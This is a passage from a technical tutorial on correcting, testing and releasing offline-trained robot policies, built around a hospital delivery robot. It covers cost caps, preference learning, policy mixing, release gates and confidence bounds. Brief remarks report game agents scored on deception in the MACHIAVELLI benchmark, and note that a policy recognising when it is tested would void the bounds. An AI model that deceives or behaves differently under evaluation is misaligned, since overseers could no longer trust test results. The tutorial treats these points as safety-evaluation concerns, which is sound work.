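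Discarding the bad recordings is a simpler correction, and it sometimes works better. With ten good demonstrations of the wall route, ReCOIL with FMR reached the goal 71% of the time and spent 9.7% of its steps in hazards. Plain cloning of only ten good demonstrations reached the goal 85% of the time and spent 6.8% of its steps in hazards. It also left less misalignment on the hopping and walking tasks. On the middle route, FMR did much better, with 2% of steps in hazards against 17% for cloning, because many of the bad recordings crossed the middle of the room before going wrong. A hospital should therefore try discarding the bad recordings first, and pay for labels when those recordings contain long stretches of good behaviour.

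FMR also needs many labels. On the navigation task, labelling a fifth of the bad recordings worked barely better than labelling none. All the tests used a limited set of distinct actions, so it isn't known how well FMR would work for a robot that can choose any speed and angle.

### A missing limit

If the check shows that the robot breaks a limit its training never included, engineers can add the limit and retrain on the same log. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that offline methods usually combine a cap on expected cost, κ, with a requirement that the policy stay close to the behaviour in the log. The log therefore needs a cost column, and if nobody recorded how many people were displaced, raters would have to add the count from video.

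The classic solution puts a price λ on cost, called a multiplier, and adjusts it during training:

score = return − λ · (cost − κ), with λ ← max(0, λ + η · (cost − κ))

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. In the hospital example, the cap is 0.1 displaced people per crowd. The robot starts with λ at 0 and displaces 0.6 people per crowd, which is 0.5 over the cap. With η at 1, λ rises to 0.5, so going through now scores −0.5 instead of 0, and the retrained robot goes through 44% of the time. The next adjustment raises λ to 0.84 and lowers that rate to 33%. The process settles at a λ of 2, where going through and waiting score the same and the robot again goes through 10% of the time, as the operators did. By choosing this cap, the hospital has in effect treated displacing one person as being as bad as waiting two minutes. A cap of 0.01 would raise that to about 3.8 minutes.

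The calculation went smoothly because training kept the robot's behavior close to the operators'. Without that constraint, the robot would go through every crowd at any λ below 2 and none at any λ above 2, so its cost would keep jumping between 1 and 0. The cost is also only estimated from the log, and if the estimate is too low, λ stops rising too soon. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, attribute the instability of these methods to a circular dependency in which the cost estimate, the reward estimate and the policy all change together.

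The multiplier performs poorly on DSRL, a standard collection of datasets for safe offline learning. Keswani and colleagues compared methods on 26 simulated robot and driving tasks, including BCQ-Lag, which uses a multiplier, and their own method, FOCAL.

| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Average cost on Safety Gymnasium tasks (limit = 1) | Average reward on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
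| Behavioural cloning | 0 of 26 | 7.67 | 0.49 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1 of 26 | 12.58 | 0.52 |
| FISOR | 26 of 26 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| FOCAL | 26 of 26 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

On the Safety Gymnasium tasks, BCQ-Lag broke the limit by more than plain cloning did.

FISOR and FOCAL train the policy differently depending on the state, instead of using a single penalty weight for violations. They first estimate from the log which states are *feasible*, meaning that some policy could avoid every future violation from there. In feasible states, they train the policy for reward while keeping it close to logged actions that look safe. In infeasible states, they train it to reduce violations. When FOCAL acts, it generates several candidate actions, discards those it predicts will lead to a violation, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If none looks safe, it takes the least hazardous one.

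In the hospital, such a method would stop the robot from using up an allowance of pass-throughs, which was the cap's oddest consequence. But the robot would also refuse to go through the crowd in the lift lobby, and it would fall 5 short each time, because people there would rather it displaced someone than waited ten minutes. A hard limit suits harms that people never want to trade for time, such as knocking someone over.

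This benchmark counts a method as within the limit if its average cost over 20 episodes and three training runs does not exceed it. On one car task, FOCAL's mean cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the runs, so at least one of the three policies must have broken the limit. A hospital would deploy only one policy, and an acceptable average does not show that this policy stays within the limit.

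Brahmanage and Kumar also use a budget, but their policy tracks how much of it remains. At every step, the policy may choose only actions whose lowest achievable future cost fits within the remaining budget. In the simplest case, a robot allowed to displace one person per round could go through one crowd and would then have to wait at the others. When outcomes are random, the method adjusts the budget after each step so that the expected total cost stays within the limit.

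They also trained policies on real records of ships in the Singapore Strait. Their method had a success rate of 88% and a close-encounter rate of 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the human crews. A competing method had the lowest close-encounter rate, 0.11, but a success rate of zero.

### A wrong reward

Sometimes the reward itself is wrong and nobody can write down a better one. People can still compare recorded episodes, and *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), which Joey Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a policy directly from their answers. It needs neither a separate reward model nor new episodes. Li, Mustafa and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Value Alignment in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out its two equations:

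P(τ⁺ preferred to τ⁻) = exp(Σ γᵗA(s⁺, a⁺)) / [exp(Σ γᵗA(s⁺, a⁺)) + exp(Σ γᵗA(s⁻, a⁻))]

A(s, a) = α · ln π(a|s)

A is the *advantage*, which measures how good an action is compared with what the best policy would do in that state. The first equation is the Bradley–Terry model with advantages in place of rewards. The second expresses the advantages in terms of the best policy's action probabilities, so training can substitute that expression into the first equation and adjust the policy until it predicts people's choices.

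If people choose waiting over going through in 95% of their answers, the two advantages differ by about 3. With α at 1, the fitted policy goes through 5% of the time, well within the limit of one crowd in six. With α at 2, it goes through 18% of the time, which exceeds the limit. People's answers are the same in both cases, so engineers have to fix α before they see the result, or check several values on data they won't need again.

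CPL learns from comparisons, which can't show that both episodes were bad. Poole and Lee tested it on their navigation task. To create preferences, they added up good and bad labels over short stretches of behaviour and treated the stretch with the higher total as preferred. With ten good demonstrations of the middle route, CPL's policy spent 30% of its steps in hazards, compared with 2% for FMR. CPL did about as well as FMR on the swimming and hopping tasks. Poole and Lee invented FMR and used preferences derived from labels rather than real ones, so their results may understate how well CPL works.

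Another approach starts from an agent that is already skilled but behaves unlike people. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, take a game-playing agent trained by trial and error and adapt it to a small fixed record of preferred play, as little as ten episodes. Their method has three steps:

1. A reward model learns to score stretches of human play above stretches of the agent's play.
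2. The method subtracts the score that the original agent's actions would have earned in the same situations, so behaviour the agent already had earns nothing extra.
3. Training moves gradually from the game's reward to the new one: (1 − k) · r_game + k · R_new, with k rising from 0 to 1.

Suppose the reward model scores waiting at 2 and going through at −1. In a corridor where the old robot would have gone through, waiting earns 2 − (−1) = 3 under the new reward and going through earns 0. Under the old reward, waiting scores 2 less than going through, so waiting becomes the better choice once 3k exceeds 2(1 − k), which happens after k = 0.4, or 40% of the way through training. Changing the reward gradually matters because agents tend to lose skills when it changes abruptly.

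This training still runs the agent in the game, despite its name. Only the human record is offline, so a hospital could use the method in a simulator but not with the log alone. Step 1 also treats everything in the record, including any shortcuts the operators took, as preferable to what the agent does.

Liu and colleagues measure alignment by the gap between the adapted agent's return and the human's, both under the game's own reward. In one running task, the original agent scored 103 and the "human", a trained stand-in program with different priorities, scored 2.2. The adapted agent came within 0.9 of the stand-in's score, while ordinary fine-tuning on an equal mix of recorded data and new play left the agent about 102 above it. They also compared returns under the reward used to train the stand-in, and their agent came closest to the stand-in in 10 of 12 locomotion tasks.

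Poole and Lee object that measures based on return fail when misaligned behaviour earns a similar return. The operators average −1.8 per crowd under the training reward. A robot that goes through 10% of crowds, all of which include a wheelchair user, also averages −1.8. Its gap is zero, even though singling out wheelchair users is misaligned. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of alignment without a breakdown of what the agent did and to whom.

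### Trade-offs on which people differ

Ward staff and visitors disagreed about the robot because they weighed displaced people differently, and no retraining on better data would remove that. Engineers can instead train one policy per objective and mix them when the robot runs. The simplest mixture averages the action probabilities:

π(a|s) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(a|s), with weights that add up to 1

Li, Mustafa and colleagues tested this in 2025 on one game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, using CPL to train one agent for points and another for ethics. The first scored 27.4 points with a violation score of 105.9, and the second scored 18.0 points with a violation score of 84.4. Changing the weights moved the mixture's behaviour between the two. Because a language model generated all the training episodes, the experiment tested the mixing but not whether the agents matched anyone's values. The same language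 model, given an ethical prompt and no further training, scored 24.9 points with a violation score of 90.8, a balance some people would prefer to that of either agent.

*TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, combines policies differently for robot planning. It trains a general planner on all the logged data, tunes a copy for each objective with preference pairs, and adds the copies' weighted outputs during plan generation, which amounts to averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. If every copy has the form that the delivery robot's conservative training produces, the action's probability in the logged data times exp(Q/α), the combined policy is the one that training on the weighted average of the rewards would have produced.

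The choice between the two kinds of average can greatly change how the combined policy behaves. Suppose the visitors' policy goes through 1% of the time and the staff's policy 90%. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 46%, while averaging the logarithms gives 23%. If one policy gives an action zero probability, averaging the logarithms rules it out, but averaging the probabilities still allows it if the other policy does.

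*Test-time policy shaping*, from *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, combines a trained agent with a classifier that predicts which options involve a given kind of harm. The classifiers were trained on games other than the test games, so this correction needs no episodes from the agent's own game. Their average accuracy was 89%. The agents themselves had learned by playing. As before, a random agent scores 100 for violations and deception.

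| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 29.7 | 162 | 142 |
| Classifier weight 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 |
| Classifier weight 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 |
| Penalty for harm during training | 27.7 | 106 | 98 |

At full weight, the agent earned no more points than a random one. The last row is an older method that penalises harm while the agent learns. It seems to offer the best trade-off in the table, with nearly all the points and only slightly more total violations than the half-and-half mixture. Shaping is useful mainly when retraining is impossible or when the priorities will change. It can also require a lot of weight. For example, a classifier-based policy that would go through 5% of crowds needs 79% of the weight to reduce the robot's rate from 60% to the limit of one in six.

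None of these methods determines what the weights should be. With ε at 0.5, no policy passes for both the staff and the visitors, so any choice of weights fails at least one group, and whoever sets them decides which. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* leaves the choice to future study in each field of use. Its experiments also adjusted the weights in the opposite direction, which increased violations by agents that had trained under a penalty for harm. A hospital therefore has to control who can change the weights as well as choose them.

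*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* separates objectives that people may trade off from constraints that should remain non-negotiable. Averaging two policies' action probabilities can't enforce such a constraint, because even with 90% of the weight on the safe policy, the other policy still chooses about one action in ten.

### Why the corrected policy needs new tests

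A failed question or a labelled recording becomes training data once engineers use it to correct a policy. If the policy later passes on the same material, it has learned the correction, but it may not have learned anything more general.

Test material used to choose between versions also stops being an independent test, even if no version trains on it. In TORA's safety tests, Li and colleagues tried a range of weights on each task and kept the one with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit. All six final policies were within the limit, two of them only just, at 0.92 and 0.94. Li and colleagues describe no separate test of the chosen weights. Poole and Lee likewise picked FMR's settings by comparing results on the wall route, one of the tasks they report.

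Suppose the hospital tries ten weightings, each of which truly displaces 0.12 people per crowd on average, above the cap of 0.10, and tests each on 200 simulated crowds. Each weighting has about a 23% chance of appearing to meet the cap, so there is a 92% chance that at least one will, and the hospital would keep that one. If the hospital then tested it on 2,000 new simulated crowds, it would appear to meet the cap about 0.3% of the time.

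The hospital should therefore set aside some rounds, raters' answers and simulated scenes before any correction begins, and not use them until the final check. It should split the log by whole rounds, because neighbouring rows are nearly identical. The reserved rounds will still share the log's peculiarities, such as the yellow badges, so the hospital also needs to create some new scenes for the final check.

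The final test also has to repeat the checks that the old policy passed, because correcting one behavior can make another worse. In the MACHIAVELLI games, steering an agent away from killing and physical harm tended to increase deception and spying, apparently because those were the available alternatives. Similarly, a robot that has learned to wait for crowds may block a fire door while it waits.

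## Deciding whether to deploy

The final check will give the hospital a dozen or so results on its retrained robot, some better than others. Before anyone sees them, the hospital needs to set a *release gate*, a rule that determines which results allow deployment. It writes down the exact version of the policy, where and when the robot would work, each measure with its limit, the number of test episodes, and who will sign.

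The policy should have to meet every limit. If the hospital added the results into one score, quick deliveries could make up for knocking somebody over. But a long list of limits blocks good policies too. If ten independent checks each wrongly fail a good policy 5% of the time, that policy has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. The hospital should choose only the checks that matter and collect enough data for each.

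### Coverage first, then value

Steier sets out a gate for offline policies that starts with the log. At every step of the episode, the evaluator requires:

- an effective sample size of at least 200
- a density ratio of at most 30 at the 99th percentile
- a leverage score of at most 0.5 at the 95th percentile

These are practical defaults, not results of a theorem, and Steier advises stricter ones when more is at stake. If the log fails, the developers shouldn't use it to try to improve on the operators, though they can still report a range for a policy's value and collect more data.

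If the log passes, the evaluator computes a confidence interval for the new policy's value. The data support deployment only if this interval is narrow and lies entirely above the behaviour policy's value. Steier also asks for a certificate, which is an upper bound on how far the new policy falls short of the best policy. This bound must be within a chosen tolerance.

Steier illustrates the gate with a 10 × 10 grid and 5,000 episodes of random moves. The effective sample size is 74, the density ratio 115 and the leverage score 0.81, so the log fails on all three. The developers then collect 200 more episodes by running the new policy with some random moves added. The effective sample size rises to 312, the density ratio falls to 21 and the leverage score falls to 0.42. The policy then passes the certificate check. The survey introduces no new data, so this example explains how the gate works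 but isn't evidence of how well it works. Collecting the extra episodes also requires running a policy that hasn't passed yet, which the hospital could do only in a closed-off corridor with volunteers.

The original delivery robot shows why the gate has to use a reward that reflects the hospital's values. With 1,500 logged crowds, the robot passes the coverage check because its effective sample size of about 400, its density ratios and its leverage scores are all well within the limits. It would also pass the value check under the training reward, but it fails under the hospital's own values.

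Steier counts the effective sample size per step, so even the log of five-crowd rounds would pass, although its effective sample size was little more than one when counted in whole rounds. Passing therefore supports using estimators that work one step at a time, such as fitted Q-evaluation, but not estimators that weight whole rounds.

Beating the people in the log is also too easy a test if they were careless, and in the sepsis studies an estimate above the clinicians' could rest on a few untypical patients. The hospital should keep its ε requirement as well, which has a pass mark of −2.5. The operators scored −2.3, so beating them is the stricter test here, but the ε requirement would be stricter if they had scored below −2.5.

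### A separate limit for each serious harm

Suppose a retrained robot goes through 5% of crowds and scores −2.15, better than the operators, but also knocks someone over once in every 1,000 crowds. At 150 crowds a day, that is about one person a week. If the hospital counts a fall as 100 lost minutes, the falls lower the robot's average by 0.1, to −2.25, so it still scores better than operators who never knock anyone over.

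Raising the penalty for a fall would help, but the decision to deploy would then depend on a number that nobody can choose with much confidence. It is simpler to limit the number of falls directly, whatever the average return. The hospital should also set separate limits for different groups of people, since a robot that goes through 5% of crowds on average might do so mostly when someone is in a wheelchair.

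Counting events also gives tighter bounds than averaging rewards. GS and colleagues ran a simulated robot for 10,000 episodes and found an average reward of about 22, but their guaranteed lower bound was −278 because their formula had to allow for rewards spanning a range of about 20,000 points. An event is recorded as 0 or 1, so its range is only 1.

### How many clean episodes are enough?

If the robot touches nobody in 300 test rounds, the 3/n rule of thumb puts its true rate of contact at up to about 1%. The *Clopper–Pearson bound* makes this exact and also works when there are failures. At 95% confidence, it is the rate p at which the chance of seeing so few failures would be exactly 5%. With no failures in 300 independent episodes,

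(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

With one failure, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one as well:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.6%

For k failures in N episodes, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k, which any statistics program can compute. If evaluators used this method on many policies, the true failure rate would exceed the bound at most 5% of the time, however many episodes they ran. The usual formula based on the normal distribution is inaccurate when the failure rate is near zero, and with no failures it gives an upper bound of exactly 0.

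The number of episodes required rises with every failure. To show a rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, the hospital needs:

| Contacts observed | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

For a limit of one contact in 1,000 rounds, it would need about 3,000 rounds without any.

GS and colleagues designed their tests for buyers who receive a policy as a sealed program or an online service and can't inspect it. Telecoms operators are in this position when they buy control software from several vendors. GS and colleagues also report that regulators increasingly demand ways to certify software that controls radio networks.

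Whether an agent passes can depend on how many conditions are tested. The simulated car with a 4.6% failure rate was rejected because its upper bound was 5.10% in one set of tests and 5.13% in another, both just over the 5% limit. The bounds differ because GS and colleagues wanted 90% confidence in all their certificates at once, so they divided the allowed error among the conditions tested, nine in one set and twelve in the other. With only one condition, the car's 460 failures in 10,000 episodes would have given a bound of 4.88%, and it would have passed. A developer could exploit this by dropping conditions after seeing the results, which is another reason to fix the list of conditions beforehand.

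When an agent's failure rate is near the limit, whether it passes also depends partly on luck. With a little noise added to its actions, the same car failed in 4.44% of episodes and passed, with a bound of 4.93%. This doesn't show that the noise made the car safer.

GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible. This needs more care than they give it, because repeated checks raise the chance of a wrong pass. In their table for a 5% limit at 90% confidence, a policy passes after 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. If an evaluator checks at each of these points and stops at the first pass, a policy with a true failure rate of 5% passes about 20% of the time, twice the intended error. The evaluator should either fix the number of episodes or divide the allowed error among the planned checks.

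### What the bound doesn't cover

The calculation requires independent episodes. GS and colleagues restart the simulator in a fresh random state each time. The hospital wouldn't get independent episodes by replaying ten crowds thirty times each, because it would learn a lot about those ten and little about others. Rounds that all used the same volunteers wouldn't be independent either, because the volunteers would learn when to step aside.

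The bound also depends on what counts as a failure, and the choice of cost limit mattered far more than any refinement of the statistics. For one policy, under small disturbances to its sensors and actions, the average bound was 3.3% with the lenient limit of 100 and 47.5% with the training limit of 25.

Most importantly, the bound holds only for the tested conditions. When GS and colleagues made mild changes to the layout of the car's surroundings, its failure rate rose from 4.6% to 18.9%. Running more episodes in the original layout could not have revealed this. The bound also does not apply outside the test if the policy can recognise when it is being tested.

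### Algorithms that can return nothing

An evaluator usually applies a gate after training. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), built one into the learning algorithm. They call the result a *Seldonian* algorithm, after a character in Isaac Asimov's Foundation series. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with values above 0 counting as unacceptable, and chooses a tolerated error δ. The algorithm must satisfy

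P(g(returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

In outline, it works like this:

1. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to choose a candidate that should perform well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
3. It uses the other part to compute a bound on g for that candidate.
4. If the bound is low enough, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The user doesn't need to know what causes the undesirable behaviour. UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that labelling past records in which something undesirable happened can be enough. The algorithm may return nothing because there is too little data, the user asked for too much certainty, or no policy could meet the limits.

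Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithm on choosing insulin doses before meals, using a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The comparison algorithm used importance sampling to pick the policy with the best estimated return. Its reward already penalised low blood sugar, yet it often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data, and it never proposed a policy that made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials. Under the Clopper–Pearson formula, zero harmful changes in 200 trials gives an upper confidence bound of about 1.5% on the rate of such changes in that simulator.

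The researchers also used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within the chosen limit of 0.05 and always found a solution. In a related task with five definitions of fairness, two existing fairness methods each violated at least one definition, while the Seldonian methods reliably enforced all five.

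The guarantee is that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy at most 5% of the time, across all the datasets it might have received. This doesn't mean that a returned policy has a 95% chance of being acceptable. If every policy the engineers could train were unacceptable, the algorithm would return nothing at least 95% of the time, but any policy it did return would be unacceptable.

In the reinforcement learning version, "undesirable" means worse than the initial policy on the user's measure. Applied to the hospital's log, this definition would allow a robot that displaced as many people as the operators do. Thomas and colleagues also state that their framework doesn't address harms the user never considered, so it wouldn't have helped with the blocked fire doors.

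### Testing or tuning with real trials

Suppose the hospital can run only 500 real rounds in a closed-off corridor. It could use them to test the policy or to improve it. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) studied this choice in simulated mazes, control tasks and walking robots. For each dataset, they trained 16 policies offline and then allowed a million steps of interaction.

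The method tunes one policy for a while, tests it, and fits a straight line to its last few scores to predict how much it will improve. It keeps tuning the policy with the highest upper estimate and switches when another policy's estimate is higher. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the best score possible with perfect foresight.

| Use of the trials | Average score |
|---|---|
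| Pick the best offline policy, without tuning | 28.6 |
| Tune every policy equally | 63.1 |
| Tune one policy chosen at random | 64.3 |
| Switch between promising policies | 82.3 |

Before tuning, the offline policies scored worse on average in the mazes than random actions. The new method worked poorly where policies showed no progress for a long time, as with a simulated four-legged robot, and could use the whole budget searching for a policy that would improve.

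These scores measure return, not safety, so they are a good reason to tune a policy but not to release it. A tuned policy needs fresh trials, like any other corrected policy. If the hospital's gate requires 300 rounds, the hospital can use at most 200 of its 500 rounds for tuning, and it has to finish tuning before the gate rounds begin.

People also have to deal with half-trained versions of the policy during tuning. This may be acceptable for volunteers in a closed corridor, but exposing visitors to these versions would defeat the purpose of training offline.

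### Releasing in stages

A policy that passes the gate still hasn't met ordinary visitors, so the hospital should let it take over gradually.

Deployment can begin with silent running, in which operators steer as usual while the policy records what it would have done. If operators go through 100 of 1,000 crowds and the policy would have gone through 50, reviewers can watch video of the cases where they differ. This adds no risk for visitors, but the operators' actions still determine what happens next, so reviewers could miss faults that build up over time, such as a drift to the right.

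Next, the policy can propose an action that an operator approves or rejects. This works only as long as the operators pay attention, and they may start approving out of habit. To test for this, the hospital can mix deliberately bad proposals into simulator sessions. If operators approve 8 of 20 bad proposals, their approval isn't much protection. Good results at this stage also come from the robot and the operator together, so they don't show how the robot would behave alone.

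The robot can then handle a small share of rounds by itself, perhaps 5% of those in two corridors. A computer should pick the rounds at random, since staff would tend to send the robot out when the corridors are quiet. Random assignment also lets evaluators compare the robot with the operators directly, without importance weights. The stage has to last long enough to detect rare harms. If the robot meets 50 crowds a day and causes some harm once in 1,000 crowds, it takes 60 days to have a 95% chance of seeing that harm at least once.

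Each stage needs stopping rules written before it starts. A single serious injury should stop the robot at once. For milder harms, the hospital can set a limit on how often they happen. For example, a robot expected to go through 5% of the crowds it meets should do so about 10 times in 200 crowds. If the hospital stops the robot when the count reaches 16, it has a 4% chance of stopping a robot whose rate is still 5% and an 86% chance of stopping one whose rate has doubled. Over ten batches of 200, a robot whose rate is still 5% has a 36% chance of causing at least one false alarm. That seems acceptable if a false alarm means a day of reviewing video.

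Staff should be free to stop the robot early for any reason, but they shouldn't expand its use early because the counts look good. Enough operators have to remain on shift to take over when it stops. If engineers change the policy or the robot's cameras, or the hospital changes the corridors, the robot has to pass the pre-deployment checks again.

### The delivery robot's decision record

The hospital is considering a robot that was retrained on people's comparisons and goes through 5% of crowds. It wants to use the robot in two corridors during the day. The log contains no fire alarms and no pass-throughs beside a stretcher, so the robot would stop and call an operator in either situation. The log figures come from 1,000 reserved one-crowd rounds. The contact test used 300 staged rounds, each with a newly arranged crowd.

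| Check | Limit fixed beforehand | Result | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | At least 200 | 973 | Yes |
| Return per crowd, by the hospital's values | Lower bound above −2.3 | −2.17 | Yes |
| People displaced per crowd | Upper bound at most 0.10 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Visitors' shortfall | Upper bound at most 0.5 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Ward staff's shortfall | None, because the hospital put visitors first | 0.95 | – |
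| Change in behaviour when badge colour or a wheelchair is edited into the image | At most 2 percentage points | 1 point | Yes |
| Physical contact with a person, per round | Upper bound at most 1% | 1 contact in 300, bound 1.6% | No |

The hospital refuses release because the evidence doesn't rule out a contact rate above the permitted limit. It agreed to this requirement before it knew the result. The robot displaces fewer people than the operators do, and its one contact in 300 rounds is a third of the permitted rate, but neither fact meets the requirement. The hospital also can't claim that the robot is safer than the operators, because nobody logged the operators' contacts. It should start recording them now.

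The objector does have a point about the design of the test. A robot that touches someone once in 1,000 rounds on average would fail it 26% of the time. If the hospital had planned 773 rounds and allowed up to three contacts, the same robot would have passed 99% of the time, and the test would have protected equally well against a bad robot. The hospital can adopt that plan for its next attempt, but it can't apply it to these results. It also shouldn't repeat the 300 rounds until it gets a set with no contacts, since a robot with a contact rate of 1% would have about a 10% chance of passing at least once in two tries.

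For now, the engineers review the video of the contact, and silent running can begin because operators do the steering. If the engineers change the policy, the new version needs a new record and new rounds. The safety officer signs the current record below the line "Refused: one contact in 300 rounds is compatible with a rate of 1.6%, and our limit is 1%."
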